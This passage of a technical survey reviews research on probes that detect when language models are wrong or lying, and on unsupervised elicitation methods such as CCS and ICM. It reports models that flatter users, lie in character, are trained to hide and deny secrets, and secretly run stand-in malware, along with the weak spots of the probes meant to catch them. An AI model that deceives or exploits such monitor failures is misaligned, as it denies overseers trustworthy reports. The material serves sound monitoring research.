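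### When a model's weaknesses are unusual

A difficulty detector can help decide which answers a person should check, as long as the model fails on the same questions as other models. Suppose a probe correctly predicts whether a model's answers are right about 80% of the time. A developer then fine-tunes the model for medical work, and as a side effect it fails 50 easy geography questions, in a test of 1,000, that it used to answer correctly. If the probe still predicts success on all 50 and stays 80% accurate on the other 950, its overall accuracy falls only to 76%. Such a small drop makes it easy to overlook that the probe missed every new failure.

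The opposite mistake, predicting failure when the model is right, matters more for superalignment. A probe that has learnt what models generally find hard will make this mistake when a model becomes the first to solve a certain kind of problem. People are also least likely to have an answer key that would expose the mistake on such problems.

Researchers could test whether a probe reads question difficulty by making a copy of a model forget a subject that other models answer well. They would then need to refit the probe on other subjects before testing it, because Duan found that fine-tuning alone can damage a probe. If the refitted probe still predicted success on the forgotten subject, it would be reading the difficulty of the questions rather than what the model knows.

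## Truth probes tested on new kinds of lying

Like a correctness probe, a probe for lying is useful only if it works beyond its training data, including on kinds of lie it has never seen. Ying and colleagues tested this on a wide range of statements and found that their probes transferred well between ordinary kinds of truth but did little better than guessing on two unusual kinds of lie.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

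The team built five sets of true and false statements:

| Kind of truth | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 is less than 100 | 99 is less than 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Calling a wrong action wrong | Calling a wrong action not wrong |

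They inserted each statement as a reply from Llama 3.3 70B, averaged the activations over the reply and fitted a logistic regression probe. Probes scored an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on. They also transferred well among the five kinds, with a probe trained on definitions scoring 0.99 on empirical facts. The team had chosen the layer and other settings for good transfer among these sets, which may have slightly inflated the scores.

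The first unusual kind of lie was sycophantic, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the honest half of each pair, the user favours the answer the model already gave. The model therefore agrees with the user in both halves, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. Llama changed its answer on only 8.5% of questions, mostly ones where it was unsure, so some of these "lies" may contradict only a weak belief. The results were much the same for only the questions that the model had originally answered correctly, or with a confidence above 50%.

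For the second kind of lying, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect falsehoods, so Ying's team counted true statements as lies. This label is debatable, because on the usual definition a model that says what it believes isn't lying, whatever role it is playing.

Probes trained on ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. A probe that detected only literal truth would have ranked the second kind backwards and scored close to 0, so the prompt must have changed the activations as well as the labels. A probe trained on the second kind scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, apparently because it had partly learnt to classify true statements as lies.

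### A general direction that narrow training can miss

One probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows how this is possible.

| Domain | Honest | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Flattery | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The difference between the averages for facts is (1, 1). A probe with these weights scores honest statements about facts 2 and lies about them 0, but it scores both kinds of flattery example 1, so its AUROC on flattery is 0.5. A probe trained only on flattery has weights of (1, −1) and fails on facts in the same way. With both domains pooled, the second entry averages out and the weights become (1, 0), which work on both. This general direction was present in each dataset, but training on either one alone did not isolate it.

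A different arrangement would produce the same results. Suppose honesty about facts shows only in the first entry and honesty in flattery only in the second. Narrow probes would again fail to transfer, and a pooled probe with equal weights on both entries would again succeed, even though the two domains share no entry. It would miss a third kind of lie that showed only in a third entry. Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction may be a similar combination of narrower ones. In a test on factual questions, steering Llama 3.1 8B along most of the narrow directions slightly improved its preference for right answers, while steering along the general direction slightly worsened it. The general direction may therefore be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use it.

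The pooled probe had also seen labelled examples of every kind of lie the team tested it on. Testing whether broad training helps with new kinds requires leaving one kind out of the training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B, using five datasets of lies that the model had produced itself and one set of paired honest and dishonest instructions. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers were below chance. Probes trained on five of the datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. Broad training therefore helps with new kinds of lie, but the probes still do considerably worse on them than probes trained on the same kind.

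Not every kind of variety helps. In another experiment, Al Zami's team had Llama play honest and deceptive characters and used the difference between its average activations in the two roles as a lie detector. Pooling ten families of interview questions gave an average AUROC of 0.881, whereas the best single family gave 0.911. The pooled questions varied in topic, format and type of manipulation, and this variety may matter less than variety in the lies themselves.

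### A similarity measure that explains transfer

Ying and colleagues could account for almost all of their successes and failures by comparing the probes' directions. The ordinary comparison is the cosine of the angle between two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It explained 56% of the variation in transfer (an R² of 0.56). A version called Mahalanobis cosine similarity explained 98%:

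similarity = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √[(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁) · (w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which describes how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Entries that hardly vary can't affect how a probe ranks examples, so they have little influence on the measure.

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −24/26, or −0.92, so they look like near opposites. If the first activation entry has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01 and the entries are uncorrelated, the new measure is 99.75/100.25, or 0.995, and the probes would rank the test examples almost identically. The same can happen with the real activations, which have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Most pairs of truth probes had an ordinary cosine near zero, including pairs that transferred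 very well. Right angles between probes, such as those Moreno Cencerrado's team found for correctness, are therefore weak evidence that the probes read different things.

The new measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe works well there and the other gives highly correlated scores, the other must work well too, so the near-perfect fit is not very surprising. The measure is also of limited use for forecasting, because calculating it requires a probe fitted on the target domain, and therefore labelled examples of the new kind of lie. Anyone who has those examples can test the old probe on them directly.

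### Chat training and distillation

In Ying's experiments, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model made probes trained on ordinary truth worse at detecting sycophantic lies. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Even 0.74 is poor for a monitor. For two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the team constrained the probe's weights more strongly during fitting, so its size depends on how the probe is trained.

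The team suggests that this separation may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. The experiment shows only that the two occur together. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether the separation and the rate of flattery rise together during chat training.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for a different kind of probe. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to a chat model and a distilled model derived from each. The distilled models were trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the kind of prompts used in training and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set.

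Directions unrelated to safety mostly turned by similar amounts under distillation, and how far a direction turned didn't predict the change in AUROC. As with Ying's probes, much of the turning may have been in directions that hardly affect the scores. Duan found large losses after fine-tuning in roughly half of cases, so probes are evidently more fragile for some properties or after some kinds of training.

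A probe can survive a change of model and still perform poorly. On the independent prompts, the base models' probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that saw only the text. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A cut-off that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the training set caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in the independent set.

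Tsatsos asks whether one probe keeps working on one task, while Ying's team asks whether two kinds of falsehood stay aligned. Both results could hold for the same model, since a truth probe might still work on plain facts after chat training but get worse at detecting flattery. Researchers could check this by fitting a truth probe on a base model and testing it, without refitting, on the chat version with both plain facts and flattery.

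### Perfect transfer with a shared prompt template

Probes can also transfer well because the test is too easy. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model to tell lies from honest answers in geography, science or history, with 12 facts per subject. All six transfers from one subject to another had a perfect AUROC of 1.

But every lie came from a prompt that set up a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A classifier that detected only the fiction game would also have scored 1. Nyoma acknowledges this and also tested a second prompt, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one kind of prompt and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families.

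That is still well above chance, but both prompts asked the model to deceive, so a probe could succeed by detecting the request instead of the lie. Prompt length may also have contributed to the result. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lying ones, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3, another small model, fell from 0.96 to almost 0. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the padding, so the cause remains unclear.

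The wording of the reply can also reveal a lie. In one of Al Zami's datasets, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. Checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations, because most of the honest replies claim knowledge. A detector built from characters who deny what they know flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials.

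Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, the three main detectors built from role-played characters scored 0.71 to 0.72, but 2.5% of randomly chosen directions scored above 0.733 on the same replies.

A more promising detector came from contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, while forcing the same denial after each. It scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on a Mistral model, above the range of scores from random directions on each. It was barely above that range on Qwen and within it on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials were responses to different questions, so even this detector may be picking up differences between the questions.

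### Truthful replies from a flat-earther

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes using 15 characters whose beliefs contradict reality, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. Three models answered roughly 1,500 factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. In the easier version of the test, each reply stayed with the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. The stricter version placed both the true and the false reply after the character's prompt.

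The team also built three smaller tests in which the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- In the likelihood test, a game rewards wrong answers until the model is much more likely to give one.
- In the belief test, the prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but doesn't ask the model to express it.
- In the obedience test, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets, (13), and the wrong one follows the instruction, [11].

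The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for eight earlier probes, one in two versions, and a new probe from von Klinski's team.

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
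| Honest and dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, main direction of difference | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
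| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| The new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the earlier probes did well when each reply kept its own prompt, but several fell below chance when both replies followed the same prompt. The probe that uses the follow-up question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A likely reason is that the model stays in character when it considers the follow-up, so a flat-earther who has just called the Earth round appears to have lied. This probe scored 0.99 when both replies followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so inserting replies that the model wouldn't have written under the given prompt isn't enough to explain the failure.

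Every earlier probe except the last scored below chance on the obedience test, and the last ranked replies backwards on several other tests. These probes seem to treat disobedience as a sign of lying, at least on Llama. The pattern is less uniform on other models, where the probe trained on paired replies scored 0.99 for obedience on Gemma 3 and 0.36 on Gemma 4.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple facts and added questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. One prompt told the model always to say "No" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The replies included both "Yes" and "No", labelled by whether they were factually correct. A probe trained on city and translation facts scored 0.885 with the same prompt, and adding these questions raised its score to 0.975. The perfect scores on the three smaller tests are less impressive, since the team designed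 the training data to remove those shortcuts. The result on the characters is stronger evidence, and the new probe also scored at least 0.90 on both Gemma models. It did worst on fiction, scoring only 0.69 for the wizard on Gemma 3.

A probe can pass the three smaller tests and still fail on the characters. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.17 when both replies followed the character's prompt. Some other shortcut must be involved, but nobody has identified it.

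Whether these results count as failures depends on what the probe is for. Von Klinski's team counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a falsehood may harm users whatever the model's reason for it. A probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs might still correctly detect what the model represents as true while in character. Ying's team did nearly the opposite, counting true statements from a dishonest character as lies. No single ranking of such examples could satisfy both definitions, so a probe's developer has to choose one before testing.

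### When the truth and the expected answer are the same

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to isolate the simple cause of the obedience problem. The prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. If researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are the same in every example, so no amount of such data can show which one the probe has learnt.

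In the rival conversations, the truth and the expected answer are always opposite. If the probe has learnt the expected answer, it will rank these conversations backwards. For any one set of scores, the AUROC for the truth and the AUROC for the expected answer add up to 1.

Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma 2 model on the game until it deceived rivals every time. The probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival conversations, which is equivalent to scoring 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered the true value perfectly from the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had learnt to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

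The mixed probe had about twice as many examples, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. The secret value was also in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a retained copy of it. When the model had to work the value out from a comparison, mixed probes could still recover it in most of the models tested, but none of those models deceived reliably. The fix also needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have from a model whose lies have gone unnoticed.

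Refitting a probe can also create misleading differences. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes refitted on each version's ally conversations scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, both probes were perfect on allies, but the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Ying's team also fitted separate probes to its base and chat models, so some of the drop on sycophancy could come from the refitting rather than a change in how the models represent truth.

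### Models trained to lie

In most of these tests, a prompt asks the model to lie. A model that has learnt to lie through training is more worrying, and probes do much worse on it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, first tested probes on prompted lies from 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Two kinds of probe tended to work better on more capable models. The team then trained two Qwen models to have secrets, such as a fixed belief about the user's gender, and to deny them when asked. They refitted the probes for each of the 13 resulting models.

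The results below are medians. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies recognised as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

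Both probes still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, so part of the fall in accuracy came from badly placed cut-offs. The team also gave ordinary models the gender secret through a prompt, to separate the effect of training from that of the subject. The instruction-based probe was close to chance even then, which suggests it can't handle this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, so its loss on the trained models probably comes from the training. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable, but these tests don't cover that case.

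A low score is informative only if the model believes what it denies. A model trained to deny a fact may now accept the denial, or may produce it without representing it as false. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of the supposed beliefs in most earlier models trained to lie. For their own models, they kept only cases where the model's written reasoning mentioned the secret. They also checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Versions of the two base models used the trained gender in 60% and 78% of cases on average.

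This check favours detectors that read the model's written reasoning. Another language model that did so reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but on cases the team had selected because the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build reliable tests only from lies that some existing method can expose, and a probe's score on those may be a poor guide to how well it detects other lies.

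## Stress tests of methods that work without reliable labels

Two kinds of method try to work without trustworthy labels for the target task, which are often missing for lies. Unsupervised elicitation uses a model's own consistency, instead of external labels, to draw out correct answers. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains on easy examples that people can check, in the hope that the result holds on hard ones. Both have done well on standard datasets, but those datasets have convenient properties that real ones may lack.

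### Any yes-or-no property can satisfy CCS

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known unsupervised probe, looks for a score that is confident and gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet these requirements perfectly.

The proof takes one line for each part of the loss. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe give h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version. Then

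consistency term = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0
confidence term = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

If the property is whether the question mentions an animal, the probe outputs "Yes" for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?". Its loss is zero even though the second answer is wrong.

A second theorem starts from any probe and any other way of sorting the questions into "yes" and "no". Wherever the two disagree, it replaces each of the probe's outputs p with 1 − p. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. (This requires a small correction to the original loss, which favours outputs near 0 over outputs near 1.)

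The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that a weighted sum of activations could express it. They show only that a low loss isn't evidence that the probe has found the truth. Which property the probe finds depends on other factors, such as which one is most prominent in the activations.

### A probe that found Alice's opinion

Farquhar's team gave film reviews to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and trained CCS on its activations to classify the reviews as positive or negative. This worked well with an ordinary prompt. They then introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and followed each review with a randomly chosen opinion from her, positive or negative. CCS now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with correct labels continued to work, so the activations still encoded the sentiment.

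The probe may have been detecting a repeated word rather than an opinion. If Alice thinks a review is positive, the version ending in "positive" repeats that word and the version ending in "negative" doesn't. A probe that detected only the repetition would give opposite answers to the two versions, as CCS requires, and would always agree with Alice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit this explanation equally well.

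In another of their experiments, the prompt contained examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. On company texts, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give. This result is harder to explain by repetition, because the prompt didn't include her answer to the final question. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so someone without labels would have had little basis for choosing between them.

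The effect was weaker in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, where the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce a similarly clear result. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that these changes can affect CCS probes on Gemma 3, even when the probes classify generic facts with at least 90% accuracy at the start.

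Farquhar's team also found that CCS usually agreed with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation in the activations without using consistency. This suggests that what CCS finds depends more on a feature's prominence than on the consistency requirement. They expect stricter consistency requirements to have the same weakness, because a model's representation of someone else's beliefs could be just as consistent as its representation of the truth.

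### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to solve this problem by adding a requirement that the labels predict one another. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α · (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

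Each log probability is the pretrained model's estimate for one label after seeing all the other labelled examples, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example, show the model the labelled ones, and take the label that the model finds most likely.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, such as when two different answers to a maths problem are both "true", change the pair to the consistent combination with the highest score.
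4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, sometimes keep the change anyway, but less often for large falls and later in the search.

The search can return to examples it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Suppose the right labels (false, true, false, true) each have a probability of 0.9 given the other three. Their log probabilities add up to −0.42. Labels that favoured honesty but also cheating would not follow a single idea of harmlessness. If each of those had a probability of 0.4 given the other three, the sum would be −3.67.

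Labelling all four claims "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. At a probability of 0.95 each, their log probabilities would sum to −0.21. With the usual α of 50, this labelling would score about −14 after the penalty for contradictions, which is higher than the −21 for the right labels. That helps explain why the method removes contradictions directly in step 3 instead of relying on the penalty.

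Unlike CCS, ICM doesn't need labels to determine which end of its scale means "true", because the model already associates the words "true" and "false" with some claims more than others.

### Where ICM matched correct labels

The team trained or prompted Llama 3 models with the labels from ICM, and compared the results with those from correct or human labels. The table shows accuracy on new examples.

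| Task | ICM labels | Correct or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) | not reported |

On Alpaca, each human training label came from one person, while the test labels were the majority view of four people. ICM may therefore have done better partly because individual annotators are inconsistent. The blogging task is closer to superalignment, since human annotators got only about 60% of the test examples right.

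ICM's mistakes also did less harm than random ones. When the team randomly flipped correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, models prompted with them did substantially worse than models prompted with ICM's labels. In OpenAI's experiment with partial probes, by contrast, students averaged out random errors and kept systematic ones. The two results are compatible because a prompt has far fewer examples than a training set for averaging out errors, and because ICM's labels come from the model that uses them. Labels that fit a model's existing concepts may be easy for it to follow even where they are wrong.

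In a larger test, Wen and colleagues trained a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs of responses labelled by a variant of ICM, then used that model to train an assistant. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated this assistant about as good on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The ICM-based assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, where the team suspects the human labels were especially good.

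### A private preference for poems about the sun

Wen's team designed one task that ICM could not solve. They imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and generated pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned it. The instructions were only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing.

The labels for this preference would be consistent, and a model that had seen enough of them could probably predict the rest. But nothing in the poems, the instructions or the random starting labels indicates that the sun matters, so the search moves instead towards whatever the model already associates with a good poem. A few labels from the user could supply the missing information.

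Like the harmless preference for sun poems, a developer's standard for honesty or safety may differ from the one the model finds most natural. ICM would then produce consistent labels for the wrong standard.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains this dependence theoretically. It shows that ICM and related methods approximately search for the set of answers that is most predictable under the pretrained model, and that this search works when the model's predictions are close to the truth. Reinforcement learning without labels has a similar limit. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding a model for confidence or for agreement among its own answers first improved its performance and then damaged it. How soon the damage began depended on the starting model.

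### Simpler methods do almost as well

ICM's results on standard datasets are less impressive when compared with those of simpler methods. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. The examples presumably still showed the model what kind of task it was doing.

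Next, they used the model's answers from one round as examples in the next and removed contradictions between rounds. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap, so matching correct labels on these datasets is a fairly weak test. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved accuracy by roughly 10 points with correct labels, but the unsupervised methods they tested mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They did not test ICM on the larger training set.

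One of ICM's best results also used some information from the answer key. On TruthfulQA, Wen's consistency rule treats two answers to a question as consistent if they have the same label in the answer key. If four cities are all wrong answers to a question, the method has to mark all four true or all four false, so recognising one obvious mistake is enough to mark the other three false. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule for comparison but point out that it leaks information.

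They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. They would have needed correct labels to tell when accuracy had peaked and stop there.

### Data with something more prominent than truth

Most of the same researchers then built harder tests. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual datasets make unsupervised methods look better than they are because truth is the most prominent feature, about half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without each of these properties.

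They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models and compared CCS and PCA probes with several ways of prompting the model directly. One of these, bootstrapped prompting, reuses the model's answers as examples and served as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. They also trained an easy-to-hard probe on labelled comparisons of two numbers, then applied it unchanged to the harder tasks.

For the test of prominence, each GSM8K problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama had to identify the correct one. The team added one of three distractions, chosen without regard to which solution was right:

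| Distraction | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution's answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had the largest effect because it was the most prominent feature. It could also count as evidence, since a professor's answer in ordinary text is more likely to be right than wrong, whereas tense has nothing to do with whether a solution is correct. A useful control would attribute the same answer to someone with no expertise. If accuracy fell just as much, the professor's expertise could not explain the effect.

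Two other datasets had naturally occurring distractions. LIAR contains political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, the answers from every method except the PCA ensembles described below matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. The other dataset contains online comments, and the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. The answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

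These failures are more worrying than the one with the professor because nobody planted the distraction. But an 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many political claims are true, which would lower its accuracy even without a distraction. Repeating the test on facts the model can reliably recall would help show whether the failures come from missing knowledge or from the prominence of the distraction.

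### Data in which almost every example is safe

Someone looking for rare misbehaviour by an AI system will mostly have examples of good behaviour. This imbalance is a problem for CCS because the method subtracts averages from the "Yes" and "No" activations.

Suppose one entry of the activations is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If half of the claims are correct, the "Yes" versions average 0, and subtracting the average changes nothing. If every claim is correct, they average 1, and subtracting this sets the entry to 0 in all of them. If 99% are correct, the average is 0.98 and the entry's variance is about 0.04, compared with 1 when half are correct, so many other features are likely to be more prominent.

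The results on GSM8K only partly fit this argument. When every training solution was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data, as expected. But when every solution was incorrect, they did about as well as on balanced data or better, although the subtraction should have removed just as much information about correctness. One possible reason is that some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, so some of this information would remain after the subtraction.

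A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, mostly written by GPT-4o mini as it either did its assigned task or secretly downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe didn't use them, so their balance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

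The 0.87 is striking because the probe was trained only on comparisons of numbers. It suggests that the larger model represents the truth of "this number is larger" and "these commands are suspicious" in a similar way. But with only two models tested, it is too early to expect easy-to-hard probes to keep improving with model size.

*3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, the team's shorter account of the study, explains that methods did poorly even on balanced commands because of prominent features such as length. The data also contains an accidental clue, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore identify some safe sequences by the weaker model's style, without recognising anything malicious. Removing the sequences that contain the weaker model's commands would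 show whether this affected the scores.

### Questions without a right answer

The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions scores in between. Canavan's team measured this with

relative confidence = ½Vₘ / [½Vₘ + ½Vₚ + ¼(μₘ − μₚ)²]

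where Vₘ and Vₚ are the variances of the scores for maths and politics, and μₘ and μₚ are their averages. If half of the maths scores are 2 and half are −2, Vₘ is 4. If every opinion scores 0, relative confidence is 2/2 = 1. If the opinions also split between 2 and −2, it is 2/4 = 0.5, because the method is equally confident about both.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means the maths scores are spread only about 1.2 times as widely as the political ones. A user who relied on a method's confidence to decide which answers to check would therefore get little warning that a question had no right answer.

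The low values have at least two causes. Bootstrapped prompting treated opinions as facts and ended up marking all the liberal ones correct. Some of the unsupervised methods instead learnt to distinguish maths from politics. If the maths scores are again 2 and −2 but every opinion scores 4, relative confidence is 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this second failure comes largely from combining such different kinds of text, and it might not occur in a more uniform dataset.

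Political opinions are also an imperfect substitute for questions that are too hard for the model. A model may correctly classify an opinion question as having no correct answer but still be overconfident about a scientific question that has one. Adding maths problems well beyond the model's ability would test this directly and make it harder for a probe to succeed or fail by detecting the subject.

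### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan's team tried two remedies. The first combined 128 or 256 probes, in case the most prominent one was wrong but others carried some information about truth. The probes were either random directions or the main directions found by PCA. In one version, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the existing group on most examples.

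The other remedy was to mix in easy labelled data, either by adding the loss on number comparisons to the CCS loss or by using the comparisons to weight the probes in an ensemble. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the comparisons got about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. In principle, the unlabelled data supplies features that matter for the hard task, and the easy labels help to exclude features unrelated to truth.

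The clearest success was on LIAR, where combining PCA probes avoided the preference for political leaning, perhaps because political leaning dominated only the first direction. The same approach failed on the online comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, weighting the PCA probes by their results on number comparisons gave a poor AUROC on the maths. No version worked reliably under all three conditions.

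Reversing probes that disagree with the group helps only if the group is already mostly right, a weakness shared by RAVEN's weighting of supervisors. Easy labels are a better guide, but they can't be used to rule out probes that follow a distraction absent from the easy data. For example, number comparisons contain no professors or political parties, so a probe that follows either could still do well on them. Easy examples that included the likely distractions might work better, but someone would have to anticipate those distractions.

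### How the tests favour unsupervised probes

Canavan's team decided which end of an unsupervised probe's scale means "true" by choosing the one that gave the higher AUROC, which requires correct labels. A probe that scored 0.30 would be reported as 0.70, and even random probes would average slightly above 0.5. The easy-to-hard probe already had its direction from the number comparisons, so its lead on the command data is, if anything, understated. The team also took activations from the layer where CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K.

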